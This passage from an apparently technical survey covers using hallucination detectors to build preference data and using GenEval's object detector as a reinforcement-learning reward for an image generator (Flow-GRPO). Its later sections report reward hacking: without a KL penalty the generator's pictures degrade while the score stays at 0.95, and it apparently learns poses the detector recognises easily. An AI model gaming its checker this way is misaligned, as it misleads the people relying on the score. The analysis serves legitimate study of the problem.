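| Detector, weighted by severity | 5.3% | 47.3% |

Rewriting without the detector's marks barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the detector. The trained model also mentioned fewer real objects, so some of the improvement came from mentioning less. But coverage fell by only 3.7 points while the error rate fell by 41, so mentioning less is unlikely to explain the whole result. Descriptions of relations and actions improved less than those of objects and counts, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of relation errors in the training pairs.

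In their survey, Chen and colleagues point out that detectors reduce the need for expensive human annotation when researchers build benchmarks. Detectors also reduce that need for preference data. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $600 with their pipeline (about 4 cents per pair), $1,600 with GPT-4V (10 cents) and $4,800 with human annotators (30 cents). Checking each answer with the full OmniHallu pipeline would cost 12 cents, before any rewriting.

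This use suits a model that still makes many mistakes. Given the detector's error rates on MHaluBench, about 69% of its flags should be right if a quarter of the model's claims are wrong. If training lowers the share of wrong claims to 5%, only 26% of the flags would be right, and most corrections in a second round would change true claims. That round would therefore need a more precise detector.

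### Checkers as rewards for image generators

When a checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the generator can exploit the checker's errors. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards from GenEval's object detector and colour check.

The generator starts with random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. Normally the starting noise determines the result. Liu and colleagues added randomness to each step so that the generator could try different versions of a picture. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of images, the checker scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely, as it does with the answers of OmniHallu's verifier. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per image in training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast.

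The rewards give partial credit. For counting, the reward is

1 − |number drawn − number requested|/number requested,

so five candles instead of four earn 0.75. For colours and positions, the generator gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. In a separate experiment on lettering, the reward is 1 minus the number of letter edits needed, divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. "BIRTDAY" instead of "BIRTHDAY" earns 0.875, though it would fail UniHD's check outright.

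Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, above GPT-4o's 0.84. The score for positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and for counting from 0.50 to 0.95. In a separate experiment, accuracy on lettering rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

A generator can raise such a score without producing better pictures. GenEval doesn't assess image quality, so an ugly or distorted image loses nothing as long as the detector recognizes its contents. To limit this, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

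objective = reward − β × D(new model, original model),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also scored image quality on other prompts with automatic metrics that played no part in the GenEval training.

| Model | GenEval | Quality (DeQA) | Aesthetic score | Preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
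| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

Both trained versions have the same GenEval score, even though the pictures became much worse without the penalty. The penalty mostly prevented this decline but made training longer, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional exploitation of the reward on certain prompts. When they used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward without the penalty, quality held up but the generator converged on a single style and drew nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

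Much of the improvement in following prompts seems real. After training on 60 kinds of object, the generator's score on 20 others rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on counts of two to four, its accuracy at generating five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, its score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for two-dimensional positions and from 0.59 to 0.68 for counting, but fell slightly for texture.

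However, 0.95 is suspiciously high for this checker. Kamath and colleagues' figures imply that GenEval passed at most 88% of the Qwen-Image pictures that people accepted, and at most 81% of Gemini's. Even a generator whose pictures people always accept should score below 0.95 if those pictures are as hard for the detector as Qwen-Image's. The trained model has probably also learned to draw objects in ways the detector recognizes easily, such as from familiar angles and without overlap. That may be harmless, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often people would accept the pictures.

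Replacing GenEval with a more thorough checker during training would be expensive. Liu and colleagues' method needed 5,600 training steps to reach a GenEval score of 0.95. At only 100 images per step, 560,000 checks would cost about $11,000 with self-check and $67,000 with the full OmniHallu pipeline. A cheaper compromise is to train with the object detector and use the expensive checker, or human reviewers, on a sample of the results.

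According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later method, TempFlow-GRPO, reached a GenEval score of 0.97 in 3,800 steps. The difference between 0.95 and 0.97 is much smaller than the known disagreement between GenEval and people, so only human judgments or a checker not used in training could show whether the pictures improved.
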